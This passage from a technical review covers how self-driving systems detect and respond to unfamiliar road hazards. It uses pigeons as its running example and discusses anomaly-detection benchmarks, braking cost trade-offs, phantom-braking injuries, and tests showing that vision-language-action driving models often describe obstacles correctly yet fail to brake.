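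Researchers judge such methods mainly by average precision (AP) and the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95). Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that a system flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous. AP summarises precision over all possible thresholds. To calculate it, we rank the pixels by score, note the precision at each anomalous pixel, and take the mean. If three anomalous pixels have ranks 1, 2 and 5, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the AP is 87 per cent. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a system flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones.

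SegmentMeIfYouCan, a widely used test, has one set of photographs with large and varied anomalies and another with small obstacles on the road, some photographed at night or in bad weather. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares many methods on this test, five of which are in the table. PEBAL uses energy and RPL+CoroCL uses a small additional network, and both train on pasted objects. Maskomaly uses a network that proposes whole regions instead of judging pixels one by one, and flags areas that no high-confidence region covers. Yan and Elger's method extends Maskomaly.

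| Method | AP, large anomalies | FPR95, large anomalies | AP, small obstacles | FPR95, small obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 40.4% | 60.2% | 43.4% | 3.8% |
| PEBAL | 53.1% | 36.7% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| RPL+CoroCL | 88.6% | 7.2% | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| Maskomaly | 94.1% | 2.8% | 88.5% | 2.8% |
| Yan and Elger | 92.8% | 2.9% | 93.2% | 0.4% |

The best methods are far better than softmax confidence, but these scores come from only 10 photographs of large anomalies and 30 of small obstacles, so one unusual photograph can change them noticeably. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) found a similar gap when counting objects instead of pixels. On a scale up to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections, older methods based on confidence scored below 12 for small obstacles, while Mask2Anomaly, another method that works with whole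 regions, reached 69.8.

PEBAL's results vary widely between tests. On a different test, in which the anomalies are objects pasted into street scenes, its AP was 92 per cent. PEBAL was trained on pasted objects, so it may have partly learned to detect pasting, although RPL+CoroCL was also trained on them and did well on both kinds of test.

A low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms, because most of a road is normal. Suppose the road fills 830,000 pixels of an image and an obstacle fills 2,500. At the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the obstacle, or 2,375 pixels, softmax confidence would also flag about 31,500 pixels of ordinary road. Yan and Elger's method would flag about 3,400, which is still more than the number of obstacle pixels caught. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs that includes animals, rocks and debris, their method had an FPR95 of 28.9 per cent, and the best method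 in the comparison had 6.9 per cent.

Lidar results are weaker. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) released what they believe is the first public dataset of road anomalies with detailed three-dimensional labels. According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the dataset has 72 driving sequences, some with objects that turned up in traffic and others with objects that the researchers placed there, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. One baseline method was a deep ensemble, which runs several copies of a network and treats disagreement between them as a sign of something unfamiliar. Its AP was 6.9 per cent, its FPR95 was 37.3 per cent, and it found 17.7 per cent of the objects. The method was not designed for lidar, so these scores do not show the limit of what lidar can do.

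All these tests define an anomaly by a list. For Yan and Elger, it is anything outside the 19 categories of Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs that has no category for animals. An ordinary pigeon is therefore an anomaly, however many pigeons the cameras have recorded. If developers add a bird category, a pigeon with a broken wing counts as a normal bird, and a good anomaly detector should not flag it. Anomaly detection can flag a new kind of object, but it is not designed to flag a familiar one that is about to behave differently.

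### Matching image regions to words

Open-vocabulary detection replaces the fixed list of categories with words that developers can change without retraining. It usually relies on a network such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP turns an image into one embedding and a phrase into another, and training brings matching pairs closer together. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

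similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A detector proposes regions of the image that might contain an object and compares each with phrases such as "a pigeon" and "a paper bag". It then multiplies the similarities by a constant, for instance 100, and applies a softmax to turn them into probabilities. If a region has a similarity of 0.27 to "a pigeon", 0.25 to "a paper bag" and 0.21 to "a traffic cone", the probabilities are 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent.

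The vocabulary is open only in that anyone can edit it. If nobody has put "a pigeon" on the list, the model labels the same region a paper bag with a probability of 98 per cent. A closed-set classifier has the same problem.

Yan and Elger use CLIP to check possible anomalies. Their software takes the region that the network identifies as road, fills in its outline, and treats any hole as a possible object. CLIP compares each hole with the 19 Cityscapes categories. The software treats the object as normal if one category has a probability above 80 per cent, and otherwise as an anomaly. They also tried adding vague phrases such as "something unusual in a driving scene", which can take up some of the probability when no category fits. On 100 photographs of lost cargo and similar objects, this raised the AP from 67.4 to 75.0 per cent. On SegmentMeIfYouCan it made almost no difference.

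### What 2COOOL asked for

Two COOOL ("Challenge Of Out-Of-Label") workshops in 2025 tested how well such tools deal with hazards that no label covers. The organisers describe both in *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025). The first used more than 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Entrants had to detect when the driver reacted, identify the hazard and describe it.

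Duong and Gomez-Krämer (2025) describe their winning method in *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos*. With no labelled hazards to train on, they combined simple rules, for example that a hazard tends to be near the centre of the picture, to move differently from the car with the dashcam, and not to be a car or a traffic light. They scored 0.52 on the 92 per cent of the data that decided the result.

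That score is not a good estimate of how a driverless car would do. The organisers supplied boxes around the objects, so entrants only had to choose among them. One rule favoured objects that appeared around when the driver braked or shouted, a clue that a car without a driver doesn't have. Also, only the first 35 characters of each description counted towards the score, so Duong and Gomez-Krämer filled that space with the highest-scoring single words.

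The task at the second workshop, 2COOOL, held in Honolulu in October 2025, was to produce a written incident report for each clip in a set of dashcam videos. The organisers had annotated about 700 videos and split the task into five steps: estimate when the hazard begins, decide whether the clip contains a hazard, an accident or neither, identify the type, count the vehicles, people and animals involved, and judge how severe any crash was. A model that handles both images and language could then turn the answers into a report, for example about a deer running across the road and forcing the driver to brake.

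*Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi, 2025) reports that the team's entry came second of 29 on the open leaderboard, scoring 0.150 against the winner's 0.152. The scores measure how far a report's wording and content overlap with reference texts. A correct report in other words can therefore score badly, and a score of 0.15 does not mean that 85 per cent of the reports were wrong. When three people compared two of the team's own candidates without being told which was which, they had no clear preference, although the candidates' scores differed by more than those of the top two teams.

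Yokoi and colleagues judged the reports mostly accurate but sometimes wrong about left and right, which is a serious mistake for a car that has to steer round an animal. Each video also took a few minutes to process on eight powerful chips. The competition therefore tested whether a system can explain a strange hazard afterwards, which is useful for searching recordings, but not whether a car can avoid one.

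### When should a car brake?

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and the car detects every object in its path, it still has to decide how to respond to each one. If it treats every occupied space as solid, it will stop for empty bags, manhole steam dense enough to reflect lidar pulses, and birds that would have flown away a second later.

Let *p* be the chance that driving on leads to a harmful collision, *C* the cost of that collision and *B* the cost of braking, which includes delay, discomfort and the risk that somebody hits the car from behind. Driving on costs p × C on average. Braking costs *B*, if we assume that it always prevents the collision. Braking is therefore better when p × C > B, which we can rearrange as

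brake if p > B / C

The car should brake when the chance of a harmful collision exceeds the cost of braking divided by the cost of the collision. In the invented numbers below, hard braking has a cost of 1.

| Object | Chance of a harmful collision | Cost of the collision | Brake above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper bag | 0.001%, in case it holds something heavy | 1,000 | 0.1% | Drive on |
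| Flock on an ordinary road | 1% | 20 | 5% | Drive on |
| Flock that somebody is feeding | 50% | 20 | 5% | Brake |
| Unknown low object | 2%, in case it is a block of concrete | 1,000 | 0.1% | Brake |

The penalty of 20 for hitting a pigeon is a value judgement, and somebody who cares more about pigeons would brake at a lower chance of hitting one. With a lorry close behind, the penalty for braking might also be 12 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold for the flock from 5 to 60 per cent. The car should then not brake hard even for the birds that somebody is feeding.

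The chance in the formula depends on what the object is and what it will do. The unknown low object in the last row might be the same paper bag as in the first, and the decision differs only because the system has not recognised it and has to allow for concrete. The two flocks may look identical in an occupancy map, but one will probably leave and the other will probably stay. A system that has only the map must use the same chance for every small filled space. It will brake for every bag and every flock if it uses 2 per cent and assumes a severe collision, but it will drive into the concrete if it uses the figure for paper bags.

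Ignoring everything that isn't solid would not work either. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. Smoke and steam can be harmless to drive through, but smoke may mean there is a fire behind it.

### What needless braking costs

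Engineers call unnecessary braking phantom braking. Reports of injured test drivers suggest that it is dangerous. A company that worries only about collisions might give this danger almost no weight, and its cars would then brake at almost any chance of harm.

In 2026 TechCrunch obtained injury records that employers submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that the records list at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test cars in 2024 and 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.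 Engadget writes that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury and that the cars often braked for debris that did not exist.

We can't tell from the records how often phantom braking hurts somebody. Engadget notes that they are incomplete, because employers have to report only some injuries. The totals also include swerves, and Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that the number of injuries grew as the companies drove more test miles. Test cars may also run software that is not yet ready for passengers. But the injured people knew they were in a test car, and a passenger looking at a phone may be less prepared for a sudden stop.

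Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, as saying that self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside. The study appears to be Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), *Too Afraid to Drive*, and its findings are narrower. The researchers built a program to search for harmless arrangements of objects that make a driving system stop or give up a manoeuvre. They ran it on three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and found nine weaknesses. Seven could make the car stop permanently, for example because of cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road.

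One weakness of Apollo's planner is that it adds the same 40 cm safety margin to every stationary obstacle, whatever it is. It treats the lane as blocked if less than the car's width of 2.11 metres remains. If a lane is 2.7 metres wide and there is a cardboard box 10 cm outside each edge, each margin reaches 30 cm into the lane. That leaves 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 metres, so the car stops. Yet the boxes are 2.9 metres apart, and the car could pass between them with almost 40 cm to spare on each side. A driver would probably accept that gap between cardboard boxes but might want more beside a child.

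The study does not measure how often such stops happen in traffic. Wan and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, mainly in simulation and with sensor recordings from a real vehicle. The planners they tested followed rules written by programmers. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, says that a car can't distinguish objects left by accident from objects that somebody placed to stop it (UC Irvine, 2022), so the weakness matters with or without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that did not block the road. It called remote operators twice, which made things worse, and the trip ended more than ten minutes late.

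### Slowing down to watch

Many people would reply that the car can slow down a little and see what the birds do, instead of either driving on or braking hard. In the invented example, suppose slowing gently carries a penalty of 0.1. For the flock on an ordinary road, the average penalty for driving on is 1% × 20 = 0.2. The average penalty for slowing down and braking only if the birds stay is 0.1 + 1% × 1 = 0.11, which is lower than for either driving on or braking hard at once.

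Driving more slowly gives the car considerably more time to decide. Suppose it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 11 metres from 30 km/h. If the birds are 30 metres away, the car must decide within 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h but has 2.3 seconds at 30 km/h.

More observations also help filter out false alarms. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues for using video instead of single images, because a real obstacle in one frame is likely to appear in the next ones too. A reflection that lasts for one frame then no longer triggers the brakes. However, waiting for more frames can delay braking dangerously, as Uber's built-in one-second delay showed in Tempe, and the network can mistake a wet patch for an object in every frame.

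Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015) describes how one of the company's cars met a person on a skateboard pulled by a dog. No engineer had written a program for that, but the car detected the person and how they were moving, and slowing down and leaving some space was enough. This is a single case that Waymo chose to publish, and the car did recognise the most important part of it, the person.

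For pigeons, the method depends on when the birds react. After watching a truck pass many times, DeVault's pigeons took off when it was about 7 metres away on average. A car doing 30 km/h would have to start braking at 11 metres, before it could detect whether such birds were going to leave. On the same assumptions about braking, it would have to slow to roughly 22 km/h to wait for them to take off, so slowing "a little" from 50 km/h may not be enough.

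The car also has to start slowing down early. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 31 metres. To reach 30 km/h by the time the birds are 30 metres away, the car must start slowing about 61 metres from them. At that distance, the lidar in the earlier example misses a single pigeon about a third of the time.

Watching an object helps most when its movement shows what it is. Steam drifts apart, an empty bag slides in the wind, and healthy pigeons usually fly off. A block of concrete, a bag caught on a drain cover and a pigeon with a broken wing all stay still. The car can stop in front of any of them, but it must then choose whether to drive over the object, steer round it or wait. Watching a motionless object for two more seconds helps only if the closer view lets the system recognise it.

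## Do models pretrained on internet data bring the missing knowledge?

A car that has stopped in front of a motionless bird needs some knowledge of birds to choose its next move, and driving recordings contain few examples to learn from. The internet has many more, including videos of pigeons taking off in front of children, dogs and bicycles, and written explanations of why a bird with a damaged wing stays on the ground. Several companies and universities now build driving systems on networks pretrained on such material, hoping that some of this knowledge will help with driving.

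### How the models are built

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and outputs text. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training it further to output a path for the car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation of its reasoning, for instance that the car should stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and then outputs 64 points for the car to follow over the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA had already trained the VLM inside it on 3.7 million questions about images and videos to give it some physical common sense.

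A separate part of the network, the action head, produces the path by a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in small steps:

new x = x + Δt × v(x, t, c)

Here *x* is the unfinished path, *t* is how far the process has got, Δt is the size of a step and *v* is the correction the action head outputs. The letter *c* stands for everything the head receives from the rest of the network, including the images, the written reasoning and the car's recent speed. During training, the software mixes noise into paths that human drivers took, and the action head learns the corrections that lead back to them. The action head therefore learns to drive by imitation, even if the VLM has learned from internet data.

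NVIDIA argues that imitation alone is unreliable in rare situations because the recordings contain so few examples of them, and that a model that reasons in text can consider alternatives before it acts. The company reports that its reasoning model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on challenging cases than a version that outputs only a path, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters in simulation.

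A world-action model (WAM) starts from a network pretrained to generate video. As *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) explains, a VLA mainly predicts actions, while a WAM also predicts how its surroundings will change. The idea comes from robotics, where *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a robot model that generates future video and movements together. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveWAM*, adapted a video generator to driving. Their model divides time into short chunks. It first generates the next chunk of video in compressed form, then outputs the driving that would fit that video. Training adds up two errors:

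loss = video error + β × driving error

where β is a number that sets the balance between them.

Shi and colleagues point out that VLMs learn mostly from still images with captions, whereas video generators learn how things move and how a scene develops. A photograph of a pigeon on asphalt does not show whether the bird left, but a network that generates the next two seconds of the street has to predict where the pigeon will be. Video generators have less information about what the car should do, so DriveWAM also receives written guidance from a VLM at every step. *SimWAM* (2026) uses video prediction only during training and skips it on the road to save time, so anything it has learned about how birds move must already be in the network's weights.

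These models do well on the usual tests, but that is little evidence that they can handle rare hazards. For example, SimWAM scored 91.9 on NAVSIM, barely more than the planner in *Driving on Memory* that used no camera images.

### A pedestrian two seconds ahead

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs and WAMs respond when something blocks the road. It uses 3,228 real scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from a public NVIDIA collection, with the car moving at 5 to 40 km/h. It adds a computer-generated crossing pedestrian, standing pedestrian or stationary car to the current and past frames of each scene, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Like Fail2Drive, it is a paired test, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes is due to the object.

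Each object went where the front of the recorded car had been 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. A car that drove on as recorded would therefore hit it. If the car's speed *v* is constant and the object is τ seconds ahead, the distance is v × τ, and stopping just short of the object takes a deceleration of

a = v² / (2 × v × τ) = v / (2τ)

A car travelling at 40 km/h, two seconds from impact, must brake at 2.8 metres per second squared to stop in time, about a third of what it can manage on a dry road. At half a second, it must brake at 11.1 metres per second squared, which is more than the tyres can provide, so some of the shortest cases were impossible. Excluding those cases barely changed the results.

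The researchers had each model plan once for the original scene and once for the same scene with an object inserted, then scored both plans against that object. A plan is safe if its first four seconds contain no collision that is the car's fault and, where map data exists, the car stays on the drivable surface. The main measure, safety gain, is the share of safe plans when the object was visible minus the share when it was not. The table shows the gain in percentage points for objects two seconds ahead, the easiest case.

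| Model | Type | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | VLA | NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | VLA | NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | VLA | NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | VLA | NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
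| DriveWAM | WAM | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | WAM | NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Alpamayo 1.5 achieved the best result, with a standing pedestrian in the NVIDIA scenes, but 62 per cent of its plans there were still unsafe. The last four models in the table hardly reacted. When they hit the object, they were travelling on average less than 2 km/h slower than they would have been without seeing it. With a crossing pedestrian in view, 35 per cent of AutoVLA's plans differed from the originals by an average of less than 5 centimetres.

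Pretraining on video brought no clear advantage over pretraining on images and text. The comparison is not quite fair to the WAMs, because both received only the current image, which could not show that the pedestrian was walking. The Alpamayo models were also at a disadvantage on NAVSIM, where they received images from fewer cameras than in training and frames five times as far apart.

A standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the images, which makes it less likely that a model would ignore an inserted pedestrian because it looks fake. Another test, without any image editing, used 308 scenes with a real vehicle standing 5 to 15 metres ahead. Only the data about the car's own motion were changed, so that it appeared to be driving towards that vehicle. At 1.5 seconds before a collision, braking at 3 metres per second squared or less would have been enough to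 avoid it, yet ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM produced a safe plan at most 1 per cent of the time. At two seconds, they did so 23 to 29 per cent of the time.

Other researchers found similar failures with different edits. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removed real pedestrians from 246 NAVSIM scenes. Where the pedestrian had been on the planned path, only 1.9 per cent of the models' responses were genuine avoidance. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add hazards such as collapsed road surfaces to 3,181 nuScenes scenes. All seven planners they tested drove into the danger area in more than 78 per cent of these scenes. ST-P3, a 2022 planner that does not build on a VLM, did best, just ahead of Impromptu VLA, the best of the pretrained models.

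### A correct explanation, then a collision

The Alpamayo models output their reasoning as text, which gives some indication of where the failure occurs. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into the NVIDIA scenes, the text usually changed to mention the pedestrian and instruct the car to slow down or stop, but the path the model then produced slowed the car too little. Alpamayo 1.5 described the standing pedestrian correctly in 60 per cent of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56 per cent. But by the end of the four seconds, Alpamayo 1.5 was driving 13 km/h slower than it would have without the pedestrian, and the newer Alpamayo 2 only 7.7 km/h slower. This difference in slowing explains most of the gap between them in the table.

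With stationary cars, the models made a mistake earlier, when describing the scene. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary only 33 per cent of the time, and Alpamayo 2 only 24 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5 most often planned to keep its distance, which is the right response to a moving car. The researchers suspect that the models tend to treat vehicles ahead as moving because they nearly always were in training. A model trained only on pigeons that leave could similarly tend to predict that a pigeon will leave.

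To test how much the text influences the path, the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with an instruction to come to a full stop immediately. This raised its rate of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but it still collided in more than half of the scenes. For Alpamayo 2, none of the replacement texts changed the rate by more than 2.6 points.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) changed the meaning of the reasoning text in four VLAs. For Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective change moved the path 19 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras did. The paper also measured how often the car ended up on the side stated in its text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. Alpamayo's figure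 may exaggerate the problem, because its text often describes only a small nudge to one side, and on a bend the curve of the road could outweigh it.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* that how far Alpamayo 1.5 plans to drive depends mainly on the record of the car's own recent motion, rather than on the text or images. On 120 recorded clips, removing that record changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. This resembles the shortcut in *Driving on Memory*, where a model could predict braking from the fact that the car was already braking.

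Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal image features contained information about the obstacle. They built pairs of scenes in CARLA, with and without a stationary obstacle in the lane, and trained a linear classifier on those features. Given one scene of each kind, the classifier scored the one with the obstacle higher 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet 58 per cent of the model's plans ran into the obstacle, including plans in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. The classifier's result shows that the information is available to the model, but not that the model uses it.

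All the results so far come from open-loop tests, which score a single plan against a recorded scene. A real car replans many times, so a later plan might brake harder and make up for one that brakes too gently. Cercola and colleagues tested this by making the vehicle ahead stop in a simulator that reconstructs real streets. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the vehicle in 13.

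They prevented all 13 collisions without retraining the model, by adding a term to the flow-matching step:

new x = x + Δt × v(x, t, c) − η × ∇E(x)

*E* is a penalty that grows as the path runs past a safe stopping point. ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets how strongly each step moves in the opposite direction. The same action head then produced plans that stopped in time, so it could already brake.

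For this test, the researchers gave the software the vehicle's exact position. When they estimated positions from the model's own image features instead, the share of plans that ran into obstacles at new CARLA sites fell from 65 to 12 per cent, almost as low as with exact positions. The estimates did not carry over to the second simulator. Even after retraining there, they separated vehicles from empty road better than they separated stopped vehicles from moving ones, which is the distinction that matters for a flock of pigeons.

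Models can also fail to recognise a hazard, especially one stranger than a pedestrian. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 17 per cent of the scenes and its path in 15 per cent. Both were appropriate, and for the same reason, in under 5 per cent. Another model, which the researchers trained with a reward for reasoning that fits both the scene and the path, reached 7.6 per cent on this combined measure. That is five successes instead of three, too few to show much. None of the models had trained on generated images, and another AI model judged the answers. Still, the contrast with the pedestrian results suggests that the gap between recognising and acting is only part of the problem.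 A pigeon with a broken wing might be a similar case to the falling cyclists, a familiar thing in a state that the model seldom encounters.

### More practice, weaker reactions

In the two models that Theodoridis and colleagues could examine, additional training on ordinary driving went with weaker reactions. These were ReCogDrive and SimWAM, whose developers had released a copy of the model from each stage of training. The table gives each copy's NAVSIM score and its safety gain, in percentage points, for objects two seconds ahead and speeds below 20 km/h.

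| Model and stage | NAVSIM score | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, VLM trained on driving tasks | 84.1 | +4.99 | +10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitation learning | 86.5 | +1.36 | +4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.62 | +3.29 |
| SimWAM, after imitation learning | 90.3 | +2.10 | +6.13 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +1.25 | +4.14 |

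A likely reason is that ordinary recordings almost never require an emergency stop. Training then doesn't penalise ignoring an obstacle in the lane, while any change that brings the car closer to the recorded path or helps it make progress lowers the loss or raises the reward. Similarly, in the invented example of the 1,000 pigeon recordings, failing to stop for the few flocks that stayed added very little to the network's loss. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from two models, and the largest drop, between ReCogDrive's first two stages, coincided with a change of action head.

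Reinforcement learning punishes collisions, so developers could simply add dangerous scenes to that stage. ReCogDrive's version generates a group of plans for the same scene and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward of this plan − average reward of the group) / spread of the rewards

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. If every plan in the group drives into the pedestrian and gets the same reward, none has an advantage and the network learns nothing from them. To check how often this would happen, Theodoridis and colleagues had the model generate 32 plans for each of 300 dangerous scenes. Only 1.3 per cent of the groups contained a safe plan that training would have reinforced. For stationary cars, no group did.

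### Three epochs of braking

So the researchers wrote the missing plans themselves. They inserted the same types of object into 1,957 scenes from NAVSIM's training data. For each one they kept the path that the human had driven but changed the speed along it, so that the car would stop one metre before the object. If the car starts at speed *v₀* with *d* metres to the stopping point, it brakes at

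a = v₀² / (2d), but at most 8 m/s²

and after *t* seconds it has covered

s(t) = v₀ × t − ½ × a × t²

until it stops. Take a car at 30 km/h with a pedestrian 12.5 metres ahead, which leaves 11.5 metres to the stopping point. It brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After one second it has covered 6.8 metres instead of 8.3, and after two seconds 10.6 instead of 16.7.

These dangerous scenes made up a third of the training data. In another third, the same types of object stood or moved about 4 metres to the side of the car's path, and the correct answer was to drive as the human had. Without these scenes, the network could have learned to brake whenever an image showed signs of editing. The last third was unedited scenes. Theodoridis and colleagues trained the imitation-learning copy of ReCogDrive on this mixture for three epochs, or 276 training steps. They changed only the action head and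 left the VLM as it was.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, inserted people and cars | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Safety gain, inserted animals | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving (NAVSIM score) | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The figures combine all four warning times. On scenes with nothing inserted, the retrained model planned a distance at least 20 per cent shorter in only 0.9 per cent of cases, so retraining had not simply made it more cautious in general. The training data contained no animals, and the real vehicles were not edited into the images, so the model had learned to do more than brake for the particular objects in its training set. Even so, almost half of its plans for the real vehicles were unsafe.

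Since the VLM did not change, its image features must already have contained enough information to tell whether the road was blocked. This information may not have come from the internet, because ReCogDrive's developers had already trained the VLM on driving tasks, and the experiment did not compare it with a network that had no internet pretraining.

### Few behaviours, endless scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude more broadly that rare scenes are endless, but the behaviours they call for, such as emergency braking, are far fewer. A company could therefore teach each behaviour deliberately, with edited scenes if necessary, and rely on the pretrained network to recognise when to use it. Fail2Drive's results fit this view, since its models coped much better with new objects than with tasks that needed new behaviour. If the view is right, the long tail of rare scenes is easier to handle,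 because a system trained to stop for a camel would also stop for a sofa or a fallen tree.

For pigeons, the list of behaviours is short as well: drive on, slow down and watch, creep forward, steer round, stop. But the car still has to choose among them, and the choice depends on what the birds are about to do. The experiment didn't test this kind of choice. The car had to brake or steer clear of everything the researchers inserted into its path, and carry on past everything they put at the side. A network can get all of these cases right with the rule "brake if the path is blocked". The target path stopped even for crossing pedestrians, who would soon have walked out of the way.

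The appendix lists the test animals as a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep, all standing still and side-on to the car. The smallest was 0.9 metres tall, more than three times the height of a pigeon. In Fail2Drive, two of the models responded better to animals with long, upright legs than to low ones, so success with a camel is weak evidence that a model would react to a bird at all. If the retrained ReCogDrive did react to pigeons, it would presumably brake for every flock. Braking is the right response to a camel, but on an ordinary road the car would brake repeatedly for birds that were about to fly away.

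Researchers could extend the experiment to cover this by adding scenes in which something in the path does not call for hard braking, such as a flock that is already lifting off. They could pair each with a scene in which a flock in the same place stays on the ground. The network could then no longer succeed just by checking whether the path is blocked. It would also need more than the one image that ReCogDrive receives, because a single frame may look the same whether or not the birds are about to fly.

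### Does a VLM expect a pigeon to fly?

A VLM might correctly predict what pigeons will do even if no action head has learned to use that prediction. A researcher could test this by adapting the approach in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025), which uses VLMs to predict whether a person is about to cross the road, with prompts that can include the vehicle's speed. The researcher could stop a recording while the car is still 20 metres from the pigeons, ask the VLM whether the birds will have left the lane in two seconds, and compare the answer with the rest of the recording. Half of the recordings should show birds that stayed, because otherwise a model that always answers "yes" would score well.

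Describing an animal correctly is easier than predicting what it will do. *Impromptu VLA* (2025) includes an example description of a stray dog crossing the road from left to right. A model can learn to write such descriptions from the dog's position and movement, without predicting how the dog will react when the car gets closer.

Questions about causes are closer to what a driver needs. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs such questions, and rates their reasoning from 0 to 2 on several criteria. UniDrive-VLA, one of the driving models, scored 1.24 for identifying the mechanism but only 0.74 for awareness of the conditions on which the answer depends. The rule about pigeons also depends on conditions, since they fly off unless they are hurt, being fed or used to cars.

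Choosing an action is harder still. Luo and colleagues gave a general VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their edited scenes and five possible strategies, such as slowing down or stopping. It picked an acceptable one 52 per cent of the time. When a second VLM checked each scene against a list of hazard types and gave the first a short written warning, the figure rose to 71 per cent. The first model evidently had some of the necessary knowledge but did not use it without the warning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures are probably a poor guide to what the largest models can do.

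Large models are slow, however. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.5 to 2 seconds as the typical time a VLM needs to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 28 metres. NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1, so a purpose-built model can be fast enough. Huang and colleagues use the VLM only in training, and the finished car drives without it. While a smaller network trains in a simulator, a simple detector picks out moments that might be dangerous. The VLM then assesses the risk from several frames, and its assessment becomes part of the network's reward. In CARLA, collision severity was 1.75 km/h for a network trained this way, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest rival that also used a VLM.

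A teacher of this kind could reward a car for driving on when pigeons are lifting off and for slowing down when they are not. This would work only if the detector flagged the pigeons and the VLM was right about them. People mostly write that pigeons will fly away, which is the rule Mitchell's driver follows. Most of DeVault's pigeons did try to fly away, but almost all of them started too late. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly from the internet would wrongly expect pigeons to get out of the way in time.

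## What has happened when robotaxis met new versions of hazards they knew?

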